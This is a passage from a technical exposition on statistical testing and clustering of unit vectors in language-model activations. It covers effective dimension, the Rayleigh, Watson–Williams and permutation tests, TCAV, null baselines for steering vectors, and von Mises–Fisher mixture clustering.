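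*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact density of the cosine z between uniformly random directions, which is proportional to (1 − z²)^((d−3)/2). Its significance threshold is three standard deviations, or 0.108 in 768 dimensions. *Axis Tour* (2024) derives the bell shape without assuming uniform directions, for vectors whose entries are independent with mean zero, provided that no single product of entries dominates the dot product. Activations tend to violate these conditions, because their entries are correlated and massive activations can dominate the dot product. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports average cosines in transformers, for several kinds of data, that isotropic vectors would very rarely produce.

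A better estimate takes the uneven spread into account. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal axes. For two independent vectors x and y with mean zero, the expected value of (x·y)² is Σλᵢ², and each has an expected squared norm of Σλᵢ. A typical squared cosine is therefore about Σλᵢ²/(Σλᵢ)². Its reciprocal is the effective dimension:

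d_eff = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The standard deviation of the cosine is then about 1/√d_eff, as long as the norms do not vary too much. If all the eigenvalues are equal, d_eff equals d. If 50 are equal and the rest are zero, d_eff is 50 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so a cosine of 0.1 is unremarkable. A single dominant direction can also make d_eff much smaller than d. If it carries 10% of the variance in 4,096 dimensions and the other directions share the rest equally, d_eff is about 98.

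The effective dimension describes a typical pair of vectors, but a particular vector can behave differently. In the last example, the cosine between a fixed vector and a random activation has a standard deviation of 0.32 if the fixed vector lies along the dominant direction, and 0.015 if it lies along any other axis.

Estimating d_eff from a small sample tends to give a value that is too low. The sample covariance of n vectors has at most n − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, and putting them into the formula gives roughly 1/(1/d_eff + 1/n). For example, a hundred isotropic vectors in 4,096 dimensions would appear to have an effective dimension of about 98. Measuring the spread of the cosines between different vectors directly is safer. For the 500 concept vectors from Gemma 3 27B, this spread was 0.281, about what random directions in 13 dimensions would produce.

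### The Rayleigh test

With a whole sample of directions, the natural first test is whether they favour any direction at all. The Rayleigh test, which dates from 1919, rejects uniformity if R̄ is too large. For uniform directions and large n, the quantity ndR̄² approximately follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d and variance 2d. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

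Z = √(d/2) (nR̄² − 1).

Paindaveine and Verdebout (2013), in *On high-dimensional sign tests*, proved that Z is approximately standard normal when n and d are both large, whatever their ratio, whereas many high-dimensional tests need the ratio to converge to a constant. In their simulations, the test rejected slightly too often with normal critical values and did better with chi-square ones. For a 5% test, the chi-square cutoff is Z = 1.86 when d = 10 and 1.66 when d = 4,096, compared with 1.645 for the normal, so the choice hardly matters for activations.

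The bracket in Z equals n − 1 times the average pairwise cosine. With 100 vectors in 4,096 dimensions and an average cosine of 0.01, Z is 45.3 × 0.99, or about 45. An average cosine of 0.0004 is enough to reject uniformity at the 5% level, although it raises R̄ only from 0.100 to 0.102.

Cutting, Paindaveine and Verdebout (2015), in *Testing uniformity on high-dimensional spheres against monotone rotationally symmetric alternatives*, showed that no test that treats all directions alike has more power than the Rayleigh test against weakly concentrated vMF data in large samples. If a researcher can name the direction in advance, the best test is much more powerful. It uses √(nd) times the average cosine with that direction, which is also standard normal under uniformity. With 100 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, this test has an even chance of detecting a true average vector of length 0.0026, whereas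 the Rayleigh test needs a length of about 0.019. It is therefore worth estimating a concept direction on one data set and testing it on another.

The Rayleigh test checks whether directions are uniformly distributed, which nobody expects of activations. Because activations share a common component, the test will reject uniformity for almost any sample, including activations from random sentences.

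Mudarisov and colleagues use a simple model that gives a better reference point than the uniform distribution. In this model, each final residual-stream vector has a component of relative size ρ along a shared direction, and the remainder is uniform over D perpendicular dimensions. The cosine between two unrelated vectors then has mean ρ² and standard deviation (1 − ρ²)/√D. If ρ² is 0.6 and D is 50, unrelated vectors have cosines of about 0.60 ± 0.06, so 0.65 is ordinary. Under the uniform distribution in 4,096 dimensions, 0.65 would be about 42 standard deviations from zero.

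Removing the common component does not fully solve the problem. If activations have mean zero but an effective dimension of 50, the standard deviation of Z is √(4,096/50), or about 9, instead of 1. A nominal 5% test would then reject about 40% of the time with no preferred direction. The remedy is to replace d in the formula with d_eff, which reduces the 45 above to about 5. An equivalent form needs no estimate of d_eff:

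Z′ = √(n(n − 1)/2) × (average pairwise cosine) / (root-mean-square pairwise cosine).

Centring the sample at its own average invalidates the test. It makes the vectors sum to zero, so if the centred vectors have equal norms, Z equals −√(d/2), or −45, whatever the data.

### The Watson–Williams test

Researchers often have two groups of activations, for example from true and false statements, and want to know if their mean directions differ. Watson and Williams published the standard directional test for this in 1956. Let L₁ and L₂ be the lengths of the two groups' vector sums, and L the length of the sum of all n vectors. If the groups point the same way, L is close to L₁ + L₂. If they do not, the sums partly cancel and L is shorter. The statistic is

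W = (n − 2)(L₁ + L₂ − L) / (n − L₁ − L₂).

The numerator of W measures differences between groups and the denominator measures spread within them, as in ordinary analysis of variance. If the mean directions are equal, W approximately follows an F distribution with d − 1 and (n − 2)(d − 1) degrees of freedom, so it should be near 1.

This approximation assumes that both groups follow vMF distributions with the same κ and that the points lie close to their mean direction. Activations can easily violate each assumption.

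Wide angular spread causes the most obvious failure. Suppose both groups contain m vectors from the same distribution, whose true average vector has length R. In high dimensions the random parts of the vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the sum of m vectors has squared length of about m²R² + m(1 − R²). For large m, its length is about mR + (1 − R²)/(2R). The sum of all 2m vectors has length 2mR + (1 − R²)/(2R). Substituting these lengths into W gives

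W ≈ (1 + R)/(2R).

For R = 0.5 this is 1.5, even though the groups do not differ. In 4,096 dimensions the F distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.022, so the test would almost certainly reject. At R = 0.99 the formula gives 1.005, so the problem disappears.

A rule of thumb for circular data would not catch this. The rule, given in the R documentation for *watson.williams.test*, is that κ should be greater than 1. A κ of 1 corresponds to R̄ = 0.45 on the circle but only about 0.0002 in 4,096 dimensions, so almost any set of activations would satisfy the rule.

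Rumcheva and Presnell (2017), in *An Improved Test of Equality of Mean Directions*, found the same kind of error on a smaller scale. In three dimensions, with groups of 20, 30 and 40 vectors and R = 0.45, the Watson–Williams test rejected 8.7% of the time at a nominal 5%. They transformed the likelihood ratio, which compares the best vMF fit with separate mean directions to the best fit with a shared one, and their version rejected 5.2% of the time. An older alternative uses squared lengths. For groups of n₁ and n₂ vectors, it is

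A = (n − 2)(L₁²/n₁ + L₂²/n₂ − L²/n) / (n − L₁²/n₁ − L₂²/n₂).

In their simulations with d = 100, both alternatives had error rates close to the nominal rate even when R was only 0.1. The calculation above also gives A ≈ 1 for identical groups at any R. A is the statistic from ordinary Euclidean analysis of variance, applied to unit vectors. So in high dimensions, the Euclidean statistic works in a case where the one designed for directions fails.

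Unequal concentration is a problem for both W and A. For two groups of 100 vectors with the same mean direction but true average vectors of length 0.4 and 0.6, W is about 1.7 and A about 3.7. A is larger because it compares average vectors, whose lengths differ when the groups differ in spread. The spread could easily differ if one group consisted of paraphrases of a single question and the other of unrelated questions.

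The F distribution assumes that the vectors vary equally in all d − 1 directions perpendicular to the mean direction. Unequal spread reduces the effective degrees of freedom. With an effective dimension of 50, the standard deviation of W or A is about √(2/50), or 0.2, instead of 0.022. A value 0.1 above its usual level is then about half a standard deviation above it, although it would appear to be more than four under the equal-spread assumption.

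*Efficient ANOVA for directional data* (2012) develops tests for several groups and shows that one of them is equivalent in large samples to a test Watson published in 1983. The paper's tests allow the groups to have different concentrations and do not require vMF distributions, but they do require rotational symmetry, which is a poor assumption for anisotropic activations.

### Tests of average vectors

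Ordinary multivariate statistics has a test that allows for unequal spread. Hotelling's T² for two groups with averages x̄ and ȳ is

T² = (n₁n₂/n) (x̄ − ȳ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x̄ − ȳ),

where S is the covariance matrix within the groups. Multiplying by the inverse of S measures the difference in each direction relative to the spread in that direction. But S has rank at most n − 2. With 200 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, it describes variation in at most 198 directions and has no inverse. If n is only slightly larger than d, the inverse exists but depends heavily on the smallest eigenvalues, which are mostly noise.

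One solution is to compute T² from only the first, say, 20 principal components. The components should come from separate data or from the pooled data without labels. This test will miss any difference that lies outside those components.

Another solution is to leave out S⁻¹ and use the plain squared distance between the averages. Sampling noise makes this distance too large, but dropping each vector's product with itself removes the bias. For unit vectors, the result is

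U = (average cosine within group 1) + (average cosine within group 2) − 2 × (average cosine between groups).

The expected value of U is the squared distance between the true average vectors, for any d and n. If each group has 100 vectors and the average cosine is 0.305 within each group and 0.300 between them, U is 0.01. If the groups also have the same covariance and an effective dimension of 50, the standard deviation of U under the null hypothesis is about 0.0028, so the result is 3.6 standard deviations from zero. If the spread were uniform over 4,096 dimensions, the same U would be 32 standard deviations from zero.

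The normal approximation for U is poor when a few eigenvalues dominate. The distribution of U is then skewed to the right, and large values are more common than under a normal curve. Permutation avoids this approximation.

### A permutation test

If labels such as "true" and "false" are unrelated to the activations, shuffling them should not systematically change the test statistic. A permutation test shuffles the labels many times, recomputes the statistic each time, and checks how often the result is at least as large as the original. The activations themselves don't change, so the test reflects their common component, effective dimension and outliers.

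A procedure for two groups of documents is as follows.

1. Choose the layer, the statistic and the number of shuffles in advance. U is a reasonable statistic.
2. Scale each token's activation to length one and average within each document, so that every document contributes one vector. Scale this vector to length one as well if only directions matter.
3. Compute U from the document vectors with their real labels.
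4. Shuffle the labels among the documents, keeping the group sizes fixed. For matched pairs, swap labels only within pairs. If the documents use several prompt templates, shuffle only within each template.
5. Recompute U from the beginning. If the original analysis searched over layers or removed principal components that depended on the labels, repeat those steps too.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 a total of B times, for example 9,999, and count the number r of results at least as large as the original. The p-value is (r + 1)/(B + 1).
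7. Adjust the p-value if the study runs several such tests.

*Representations in Motion* (2026) shows why the fifth step matters. It measured how far the cosine between two difference-in-means directions fell from an early layer to a late one, and took the largest drop over all such pairs of layers. A maximum over many pairs will be large by chance, so the study shuffled the true/false labels within each system prompt 10,000 times and recomputed both directions and the maximum drop each time.

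Shuffling can also control for nuisance variables. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) compared the similarity structure of words in different image encoders. Words of the same length may look alike, so it shuffled words only with others of the same length. It used the (r + 1)/(B + 1) formula, which counts the original labelling as one of the shuffles, so the p-value is never zero.

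The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. With 100 shuffles and three tests, the smallest Holm-adjusted p-value cannot be below 3/101, or about 0.03, however strong the effect.

Shuffling the entries of the vectors is a different test from shuffling their labels. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) used both. It shuffled the class labels to check whether a classifier could decode a distinction. For measures of how well a distinction carries over between conditions, it reordered the vector entries separately in each of eight conditions. This reordering moves large entries to different positions in each condition, so it destroys any shared anisotropy along with the structure of interest. A result above this null may therefore partly reflect anisotropy.

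Permutation tests assume that the labels are exchangeable. They test whether the two groups have the same distribution, so unequal spread can cause a rejection even if the averages are equal. The risk is greatest when the group sizes differ. Suppose a group of 20 documents has total variance 0.8 and a group of 200 has 0.2. Noise alone produces an average squared distance of 0.041 between the group averages, but shuffled labels produce only 0.014. The two figures would match if the groups were the same size.

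### Tokens, documents and error bars

Averaging within texts can change the result completely. Suppose ten texts of 100 tokens each share no common direction, but tokens in the same text have an average cosine of 0.2. If we treat the 1,000 tokens as independent vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the Rayleigh statistic is about 900.

If each text contributes m tokens and the deviations of two tokens in the same text have correlation c, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)c times what it would be with independent tokens. With m = 100 and c = 0.2, the factor is 20.8, so averaging 1,000 tokens from 10 texts gives the same variance as averaging about 48 independent tokens. Taking 1,000 tokens from each text instead raises the equivalent number only to about 50, so adding texts would help far more than using longer ones.

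The bootstrap can estimate how uncertain a mean direction is. It draws a new sample of documents with replacement, keeps all the tokens of each chosen document, recomputes the mean direction and records the angle between the new mean and the original. After a thousand repetitions, the angles show how much the mean direction depends on the choice of documents. Resampling individual tokens instead of documents would make the mean direction look far too stable.

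The bootstrap underestimates the error in the average direction when the vectors' directions barely agree. It measures the angles between resampled averages and the sample average. Noise tends to make the sample average longer than the true average, and the same amount of noise changes a longer vector's direction less. With 100 vectors, the bootstrap gives the correct error of about 10° if the true average vector has length 0.5, but if that length is 0.05, it gives about 42° instead of 63°.

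Split-half cosine does not have this bias. We divide the documents at random into two equal halves, compute the direction from each half and take the cosine s between them. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it does not make them agree. For the direction computed from all the documents, the cosine with the true direction is approximately

√(2s/(1 + s)).

In the two examples above, s would be about 0.94 and 0.11, and the formula gives the correct angles. The value of s from a single split is noisy, especially when the effective dimension is low, so it is better to average s over many splits. The same method works for difference-in-means directions if each half contains both groups.

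A high split-half cosine shows the direction is reproducible, but not what it represents. If all the true statements in a data set are longer than the false ones, both halves will give the same direction for length.

### TCAV and random concepts

Researchers can build a null distribution by computing directions for meaningless concepts from real activations, rather than assuming its form. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues developed an influential early example, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017).

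To test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" output, TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate activations for striped images from activations for random images. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which a small step along this vector would raise the zebra output.

Random images also produce a concept vector, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They retrained the classifier many times, typically 500, each time against a different batch of random images. They then used a t-test, with a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses, to check whether the average score differed from 0.5.

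The weakness of this test is that the researcher chooses the number of runs, and with enough runs almost any departure from 0.5 becomes significant. Suppose the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The t-statistic is then 0.9 with 20 runs and 4.5 with 500 runs, even though the researcher has collected no new images of the concept.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, tested the method on pairs that should be unrelated, such as colour for the class "apron" and texture for "great white shark". The t-test found a significant effect every time. They replaced it with a permutation test that shuffles the concept labels and retrains the classifier. They also replaced the score with one that measures how much an actual step along the concept vector changes the output probability. The false-positive rate fell to 5% for colour and 13% for texture,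 and to zero after correction for multiple tests.

They also varied the score and the test separately, using the texture concept and no correction:

| Null distribution | False positives, TCAV score | False positives, new score |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Uniform random directions | 80% | 40% |
| Shuffled labels | 60% | 13% |

Testing against uniform random directions gave too many false positives with either score, as expected if those directions ignore the structure of real activations. The network may use texture to recognise sharks, so some of the "false" positives could be real. But that cannot explain why the false positive rate depends so much on the test.

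*Explaining Explainability* (2024) trained 30 vectors per concept and used Welch's t-test, which allows unequal variances, to compare their scores with those of vectors trained on random images. Unlike the earlier test, this one does not assume that meaningless concepts score exactly 0.5. But the 30 vectors were all trained on the same concept images, so they are not independent samples of the concept.

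Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variance of the concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. The TCAV score may not stabilize in the same way, because it counts only the signs of the concept's effects on images. If a concept has almost no effect on an image, a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign.

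In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) replace the count of signs with a smooth function, so an image with almost no effect counts as about one half. They also question dividing the images among many runs, because this makes each run's vector noisier. With a suitable setting, their score from a single vector trained on all the images has the same mean as the usual multi-run average and no larger variance.

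### Null distributions for steering vectors

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its output, often by adding a difference-in-means direction. To show that the effect is specific to that direction, researchers usually compare it with the effect of random vectors of the same length.

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how much these random directions differ from the steering vector. They built a vector from 128 pairs of prompts to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. They compared it with three kinds of random direction, with 320 of each. Isotropic directions were uniformly random. Subspace directions were random within the first eight principal components of the activations. For sign-randomised directions, they multiplied each pair's activation difference by +1 or −1 at random before averaging.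 They scaled every direction so that it changed the model's output on neutral prompts by about the same amount.

| Random directions | Standard deviation of cosine with the steering vector | Draws with a larger average effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| First eight principal components | 0.338 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Sign-randomised | 0.577 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

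The isotropic figure equals 1/√d for this model. For directions drawn within the eight-dimensional subspace, the spread would be 1/√8, or 0.354, if the steering vector lay entirely inside it. The measured 0.338 implies that about 90% of the steering vector's squared length lies in those eight dimensions. An isotropic direction almost never lies mostly in that subspace, so beating isotropic directions is weak evidence that the vector captures a particular concept.

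The sign-randomised directions have the opposite problem, because some are too similar to the steering vector. A quarter of them had a cosine above 0.5 with it. The four that beat it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93, and they did so partly because they pointed in nearly the same direction. The steering vector therefore failed this comparison at the study's threshold of p < 0.01, but that is poor evidence that its effect is unspecific.

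More data would not remove this overlap. Let dᵢ be the activation difference for pair i, and u the direction of the steering vector. Under random signs, the average difference has a component along u of typical size rms(dᵢ·u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over pairs. Its total length is about rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n. The factor √n cancels in the cosine, whose standard deviation is therefore about

rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖).

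This ratio is closely related to directional agreement, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures by the cosines between the individual differences and the steering vector. Here it was 0.606, close to the observed 0.577. The simulated standard deviation was at least 0.44 in all 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer.

Normalisation causes the cancellation. Before normalisation, sign-randomised averages get shorter as n grows, whereas the average keeps its length if the pairs share a real direction. A test of whether the pairs agree on a direction should therefore compare the lengths of the averages, not the cosines between them. The sign-flip version of the permutation test compares these lengths.

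Passing a test against random directions with realistic geometry can also be misleading. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied whether language models' explanations of their answers draw on what caused those answers. The prompts stated that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, which made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose it. In one model, a direction fitted to this cue predicted it with an R² of 0.95, and intervening along it had a larger effect than intervening along random directions with matched geometry. But directions fitted by the same procedure to shuffled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

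Shuffled-label directions may overlap with the real one here too, so the remaining 24% to 39% may not be the cue's full contribution. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines between the null directions and the real one alongside the p-value. Computing them requires only the stored activations.

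## Clustering unit vectors in theory and simulation

Clustering finds groups in the data, whereas averaging and two-group tests start from known groups. Euclidean and directional clustering methods can group the same vectors differently, even if every vector has length one.

### Three algorithms on the same data

In one example, six unit vectors in the plane lie at −5°, 0°, 5°, 44°, 90° and 136°. Initially, the first three form a tight cluster (R̄ = 0.997) and the last three form a loose one (R̄ = 0.80).

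Euclidean k-means repeats two steps until no vector moves:

1. Set each cluster's centre to the ordinary average of its vectors.
2. Assign each vector to the centre at the smallest straight-line distance.

The tight cluster's centre points to 0° and has length 0.997, and the loose cluster's centre points to 90° and has length 0.80. The vector at 44° has a squared distance of 0.560 to the tight cluster's centre and 0.528 to the loose cluster's centre, so it stays in the loose cluster and the algorithm stops.

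Spherical k-means changes both steps slightly:

1. Set each centre to the average of its vectors, rescaled to length one.
2. Assign each vector to the centre with which it has the highest cosine.

The vector at 44° has a cosine of 0.719 with the tight centre and 0.695 with the loose one, so it moves to the tight cluster. The centres shift to about 11° and 113°, and no other vector changes cluster.

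The third algorithm fits a vMF mixture by expectation–maximisation (EM), a general method for models with unknown group labels. Banerjee, Dhillon and colleagues (2005), in *Clustering on the Unit Hypersphere using von Mises-Fisher Distributions*, worked out the version for high dimensions. Each cluster h has a weight α_h, a mean direction μ_h and a concentration κ_h, and f_h is its vMF density. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

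1. Compute the probability that vector xᵢ belongs to cluster h, p_ih = α_h f_h(xᵢ) / Σ_l α_l f_l(xᵢ).
2. Re-estimate the clusters, using these probabilities as weights. The new α_h is the average of p_ih over the vectors. The weighted sum Σᵢ p_ih xᵢ gives μ_h by its direction. Its length divided by Σᵢ p_ih is the cluster's R̄, which gives κ_h through the usual approximation.

The likelihood never falls from one round to the next. In the example, κ starts at about 198 for the tight cluster and 3 for the loose one. The odds are then about e^52 to one that the vector at 44° belongs to the loose cluster, which is also where Euclidean k-means puts it.

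### What each algorithm optimises

Spherical k-means is ordinary k-means with one constraint, that the centres have length one. Under that constraint ‖x − m‖² = 2 − 2x·m, so the nearest centre is also the one with the highest cosine. Without it, a centre c with length R̄ and direction m gives

‖x − c‖² = 1 + R̄² − 2R̄ x·m.

A tight cluster has a long centre, so the R̄² term penalises it more, and a vector needs a high cosine with the centre to offset that penalty.

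If cluster k has n_k unit vectors whose average has length R̄_k, their total squared distance to that average is n_k(1 − R̄_k²), and to the average rescaled to unit length it is 2n_k(1 − R̄_k). Euclidean k-means therefore looks for the partition with the largest Σ n_k R̄_k², and spherical k-means looks for the one with the largest Σ n_k R̄_k.

If a vMF mixture has equal weights, one κ for all clusters, and hard assignments, meaning that each vector belongs entirely to its most probable cluster, then its log-likelihood is n log C(κ) + κ Σ n_k R̄_k, apart from a constant for the weights. For any positive κ, the partition that maximizes this also maximizes Σ n_k R̄_k, which is the spherical k-means objective. Banerjee and colleagues prove that EM with hard assignments is the same algorithm as spherical k-means in this case, and that EM with soft probabilities also reduces to spherical k-means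 as the shared κ goes to infinity.

If each cluster has its own κ, the result is different. In high dimensions, the thin band that holds nearly all of a vMF cluster is smaller in area than the whole sphere by a factor of roughly (1 − R̄²)^(d/2), so the density is higher by the same factor. Relative to a uniform distribution, the fitted clusters have a log-likelihood of about

−(d/2) Σ n_k log(1 − R̄_k²) = (d/2) Σ n_k (R̄_k² + R̄_k⁴/2 + …).

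The leading term is the Euclidean k-means objective. So for dispersed clusters in high dimensions, Euclidean k-means on unit vectors is close to a hard-assignment vMF mixture with a separate κ for each cluster, apart from the mixture weights.

For example, one partition into two equal-sized clusters might have R̄ of 0.9 and 0.3, and another might have 0.6 in both. Spherical k-means scores them equally, because the R̄ values sum to 1.2 in each. Euclidean k-means scores the first higher, by 0.90 to 0.72, and the mixture does so by a wider margin, 1.75 to 0.89.

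### A tight cluster and a loose one

Suppose a tight cluster in 100 dimensions has R̄ = 0.9 and a loose one has R̄ = 0.3. A new vector has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the tight cluster's centre and 0.3 with the loose cluster's centre.

Spherical k-means compares only the cosines, so it assigns the vector to the tight cluster. Euclidean k-means compares squared distances, which are 1 + 0.81 − 0.81 = 1.00 to the tight centre and 1 + 0.09 − 0.18 = 0.91 to the loose one, so it assigns the vector to the loose cluster.

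For the vMF mixture, κ is about 470 for the tight cluster and 33 for the loose one. The term κ μ·x is about 201.5 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher for the tight cluster, but that cluster's log normalising constant is about 335 nats lower because its density is so concentrated near the centre. The log density at x is therefore about 133.5 nats higher under the loose cluster. The high-dimensional approximation above gives 135. Unequal weights could hardly reverse this, since the tight cluster would need about 10^58 times the weight of the loose one.

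| Method | Tight cluster | Loose cluster | Choice | Cosine with the tight centre needed to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical k-means (cosine) | 0.45 | 0.30 | Tight | 0.30 |
| Euclidean k-means (squared distance) | 1.00 | 0.91 | Loose | 0.50 |
| vMF mixture (log density) | −42.1 | 91.4 | Loose | 0.73 |

The spread of each cluster's members explains the mixture's answer. In the tight cluster, members have a mean cosine of about 0.9 with the centre and a standard deviation of 0.014, so the new vector, at 0.45, is more than 30 standard deviations away. In the loose cluster, the mean cosine is about 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.087, so the new vector is a typical member.

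Spherical k-means can therefore be further from the full directional mixture model than Euclidean k-means is, but Euclidean k-means only partly corrects for differences in concentration between clusters. A vector with a cosine of 0.6 with the tight cluster's centre and 0.3 with the loose cluster's centre would go to the tight cluster under both versions of k-means, but to the loose one under the mixture. If all the clusters have about the same R̄, their centres have about the same length and all three methods nearly agree.

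### Memberships near 0 or 1

In low dimensions, a vMF mixture can assign points to clusters with some uncertainty. Banerjee and colleagues fitted one to 50 simulated points on the circle, drawn from two clusters with κ = 4, and four points had probabilities between 0.77 and 0.89 of belonging to their likelier cluster.

This doubt disappears in high dimensions. For two clusters with equal weights and the same κ, the log-odds of membership are κ times the difference between the vector's cosines with the two mean directions. With R̄ = 0.5 in 4,096 dimensions, κ is about 2,730. A vector with cosines of 0.26 and 0.25 then has log-odds of 27 nats in favor of the first cluster, or odds of about 700 billion to one.

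These odds depend on the vMF assumption of equal spread. If the spread is confined to 50 dimensions, and the difference between the two centres lies within them, the variance in those directions is about 82 times what the model assumes. The correct log-odds are then about 0.33 instead of 27, so the probability of membership is 58% rather than practically 100%. Near-certain memberships in a high-dimensional mixture are therefore not evidence that the clusters are well separated.

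### Computing the likelihood

The constant C(κ) contains the power κ^ν and the Bessel function I_ν(κ), where ν is again d/2 − 1. For d = 4,096 and κ = 2,730, these are about 10^7034 and 10^864, but the largest double-precision number is about 10^308. Many libraries offer the Bessel function divided by e^κ, but here that is about 10^−322, close to the smallest positive number that double precision can represent.

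Small values of κ cause the opposite problem, underflow. *On PyTorch Implementation of Density Estimators for von Mises-Fisher and Its Mixture* shows that SciPy's function returns zero for I₁₀₀(0.03), whose true value is about 4.4 × 10^−341. It recommends mpmath, a Python library that can calculate to any number of digits, but this is slow.

For large d there is a simpler remedy, which is to work with logarithms throughout. A classical expansion of the Bessel function for large ν gives

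log C(κ) ≈ ν log(ν + s) − s + ½ log(2πs) − (d/2) log(2π), with s = √(ν² + κ²).

This formula doesn't overflow, and it also works at κ = 0. Its error is at most about 1/(12ν), or 0.002 nats for d = 100 and 0.00004 for d = 4,096. To turn log densities into membership probabilities, one subtracts the largest log density from all of them before taking exponentials.

Using logarithms also removes much of the reason for the mixture's reputation for being slow. Banerjee and colleagues clustered about 20,000 newsgroup messages into 20 groups in 29 seconds with hard assignments and in 3,368 seconds with soft ones. They blamed the high-precision arithmetic that their soft version needed for each vector and cluster pair. With logarithms, the program computes the constant only once per cluster in each round and does the rest in ordinary arithmetic.

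*Estimation of the number of clusters on d-dimensional sphere* (Fujita, 2020) replaces I_ν(κ) with e^κ/√(2πκ), which is accurate only if κ is far larger than d². In three dimensions, the approximation is almost exact for concentrated clusters. For d = 4,096 and κ = 2,730, it is wrong by about 736 nats per vector, and because the error depends on κ, it does not cancel when one compares clusters.

A cluster with a single member causes another failure, because its R̄ is exactly 1 and the estimate of κ is therefore infinite. Banerjee and colleagues capped κ at 10,000. That cap is too low for many activations, because in 4,096 dimensions any cluster with R̄ above about 0.82 would reach it.

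### Dependence on the starting point

All three algorithms can stop at a solution that depends on where they started. High dimensions make this worse, because each vector helps determine its own centre.

Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another. If 100 of them start in the same cluster, each has a cosine of about 1/√100 = 0.1 with their mean direction, only because it is part of the mean. Its cosine with any other cluster's centre is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.016, so hardly any vector changes cluster and almost any starting partition is final. If the effective dimension is 50, the standard deviation is 0.14 and vectors do change cluster, but noise mostly determines where they go.

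This freezing probably explains a failure in Banerjee and colleagues' experiments. They took 100 documents from each of three collections (medicine, information retrieval and aeronautics) and represented them by word counts in 5,471 dimensions. Spherical k-means with three clusters matched at most 116 of the 300 documents to the right collection, about what random labels would achieve. A variant that discourages unequal cluster sizes, started from the same random centres, gave exactly the same table of results, so neither algorithm seems to have moved far from its starting partition.

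The soft vMF mixture clustered 297 of the 300 documents correctly. It started with κ = 10, which is very small for so many dimensions, so every document belonged almost equally to all three clusters and had little influence on any one centre. As the clusters took shape, κ rose and the memberships hardened. Banerjee and colleagues compare this to annealing, in which a material settles into a better arrangement if it cools slowly. The analogy suggests that the gradual hardening contributed as much to the gain as the vMF model did. The version with hard assignments, which also estimates a separate κ for each cluster, got only 216 right.

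More data reduces freezing but does not remove the influence of the starting point. *A Geometric Analysis of Initialization Bias in Spherical K-means* (Balanov and Bendory, 2026) studies uniformly distributed directions, which contain no clusters, in the limit of infinite data. It shows that one update moves each centre to the middle of the region of the sphere that is closer to it than to any other centre. With two centres, if the cosine between their starting directions is ρ, the cosine between each centre's old and new directions is √((1 − ρ)/2). For perpendicular starts this cosine is 0.71, so each centre moves 45°.

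The calculation extends to K perpendicular centres. By symmetry, each new centre points along its old direction minus the average of all K, so its cosine with the old direction is √((K − 1)/K). For K = 10, the cosine is 0.95, which is an angle of 18°. A second update leaves the centres unchanged because they divide the sphere into the same regions as before. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so activations that contain no clusters give roughly the same result.

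This matters most to researchers who start the algorithm at hypothesised directions, such as ten concept vectors. Pure noise would also give final centres with cosines of 0.95 to the concepts, so it would be a mistake to read such cosines as confirmation from the data. Random starts avoid this particular error, and researchers can then check whether different starts lead to the same clusters.

Balanov and Bendory also study a fixed dimension d with a growing number K of random starting centres. The average squared angle between a centre and its updated position shrinks in proportion to K^(−2/(d−1)), which matches simulations in two to five dimensions with 400 to 2,000 centres. In three dimensions, doubling K halves the average squared angle. In 4,096 dimensions the exponent is about −0.0005, so the rate is almost uninformative for activations, and the formula for perpendicular centres is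 more useful. A weak real signal also changes the update only slightly. They prove that for small κ the update differs from the one for uniform data by an amount proportional to κ.

### How many clusters?

All three algorithms need the number of clusters in advance. One can fit mixtures with different numbers of clusters and compare them by an information criterion, which subtracts a penalty for the number of parameters from the log-likelihood. Each extra vMF cluster adds d + 1 parameters. The penalty per parameter is one nat in the Akaike criterion (AIC) and ½ log n in the Bayesian criterion (BIC).

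If the model is right, the dimension d has little effect on which clusters BIC accepts. A cluster of n_k vectors with a small R̄ raises the log-likelihood over a uniform background by about ½ d n_k R̄², and the BIC penalty for adding it is about ½ d log n, so d cancels when the two are compared. In a sample of n = 10,000 vectors, a loose cluster with R̄ = 0.3 needs about 100 members for BIC to accept it, but only about 20 for AIC.

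Rossi and Barbaro (2022), in *Mixture of von Mises-Fisher distribution with sparse prototypes*, tested both criteria on simulated vMF data with four clusters in 100 dimensions. With 1,000 vectors, BIC gave the right number of clusters and AIC gave too many. BIC did worse with 200 vectors, but it improved when they added a penalty that sets many entries of the mean directions to exactly zero, because this reduces the number of parameters.

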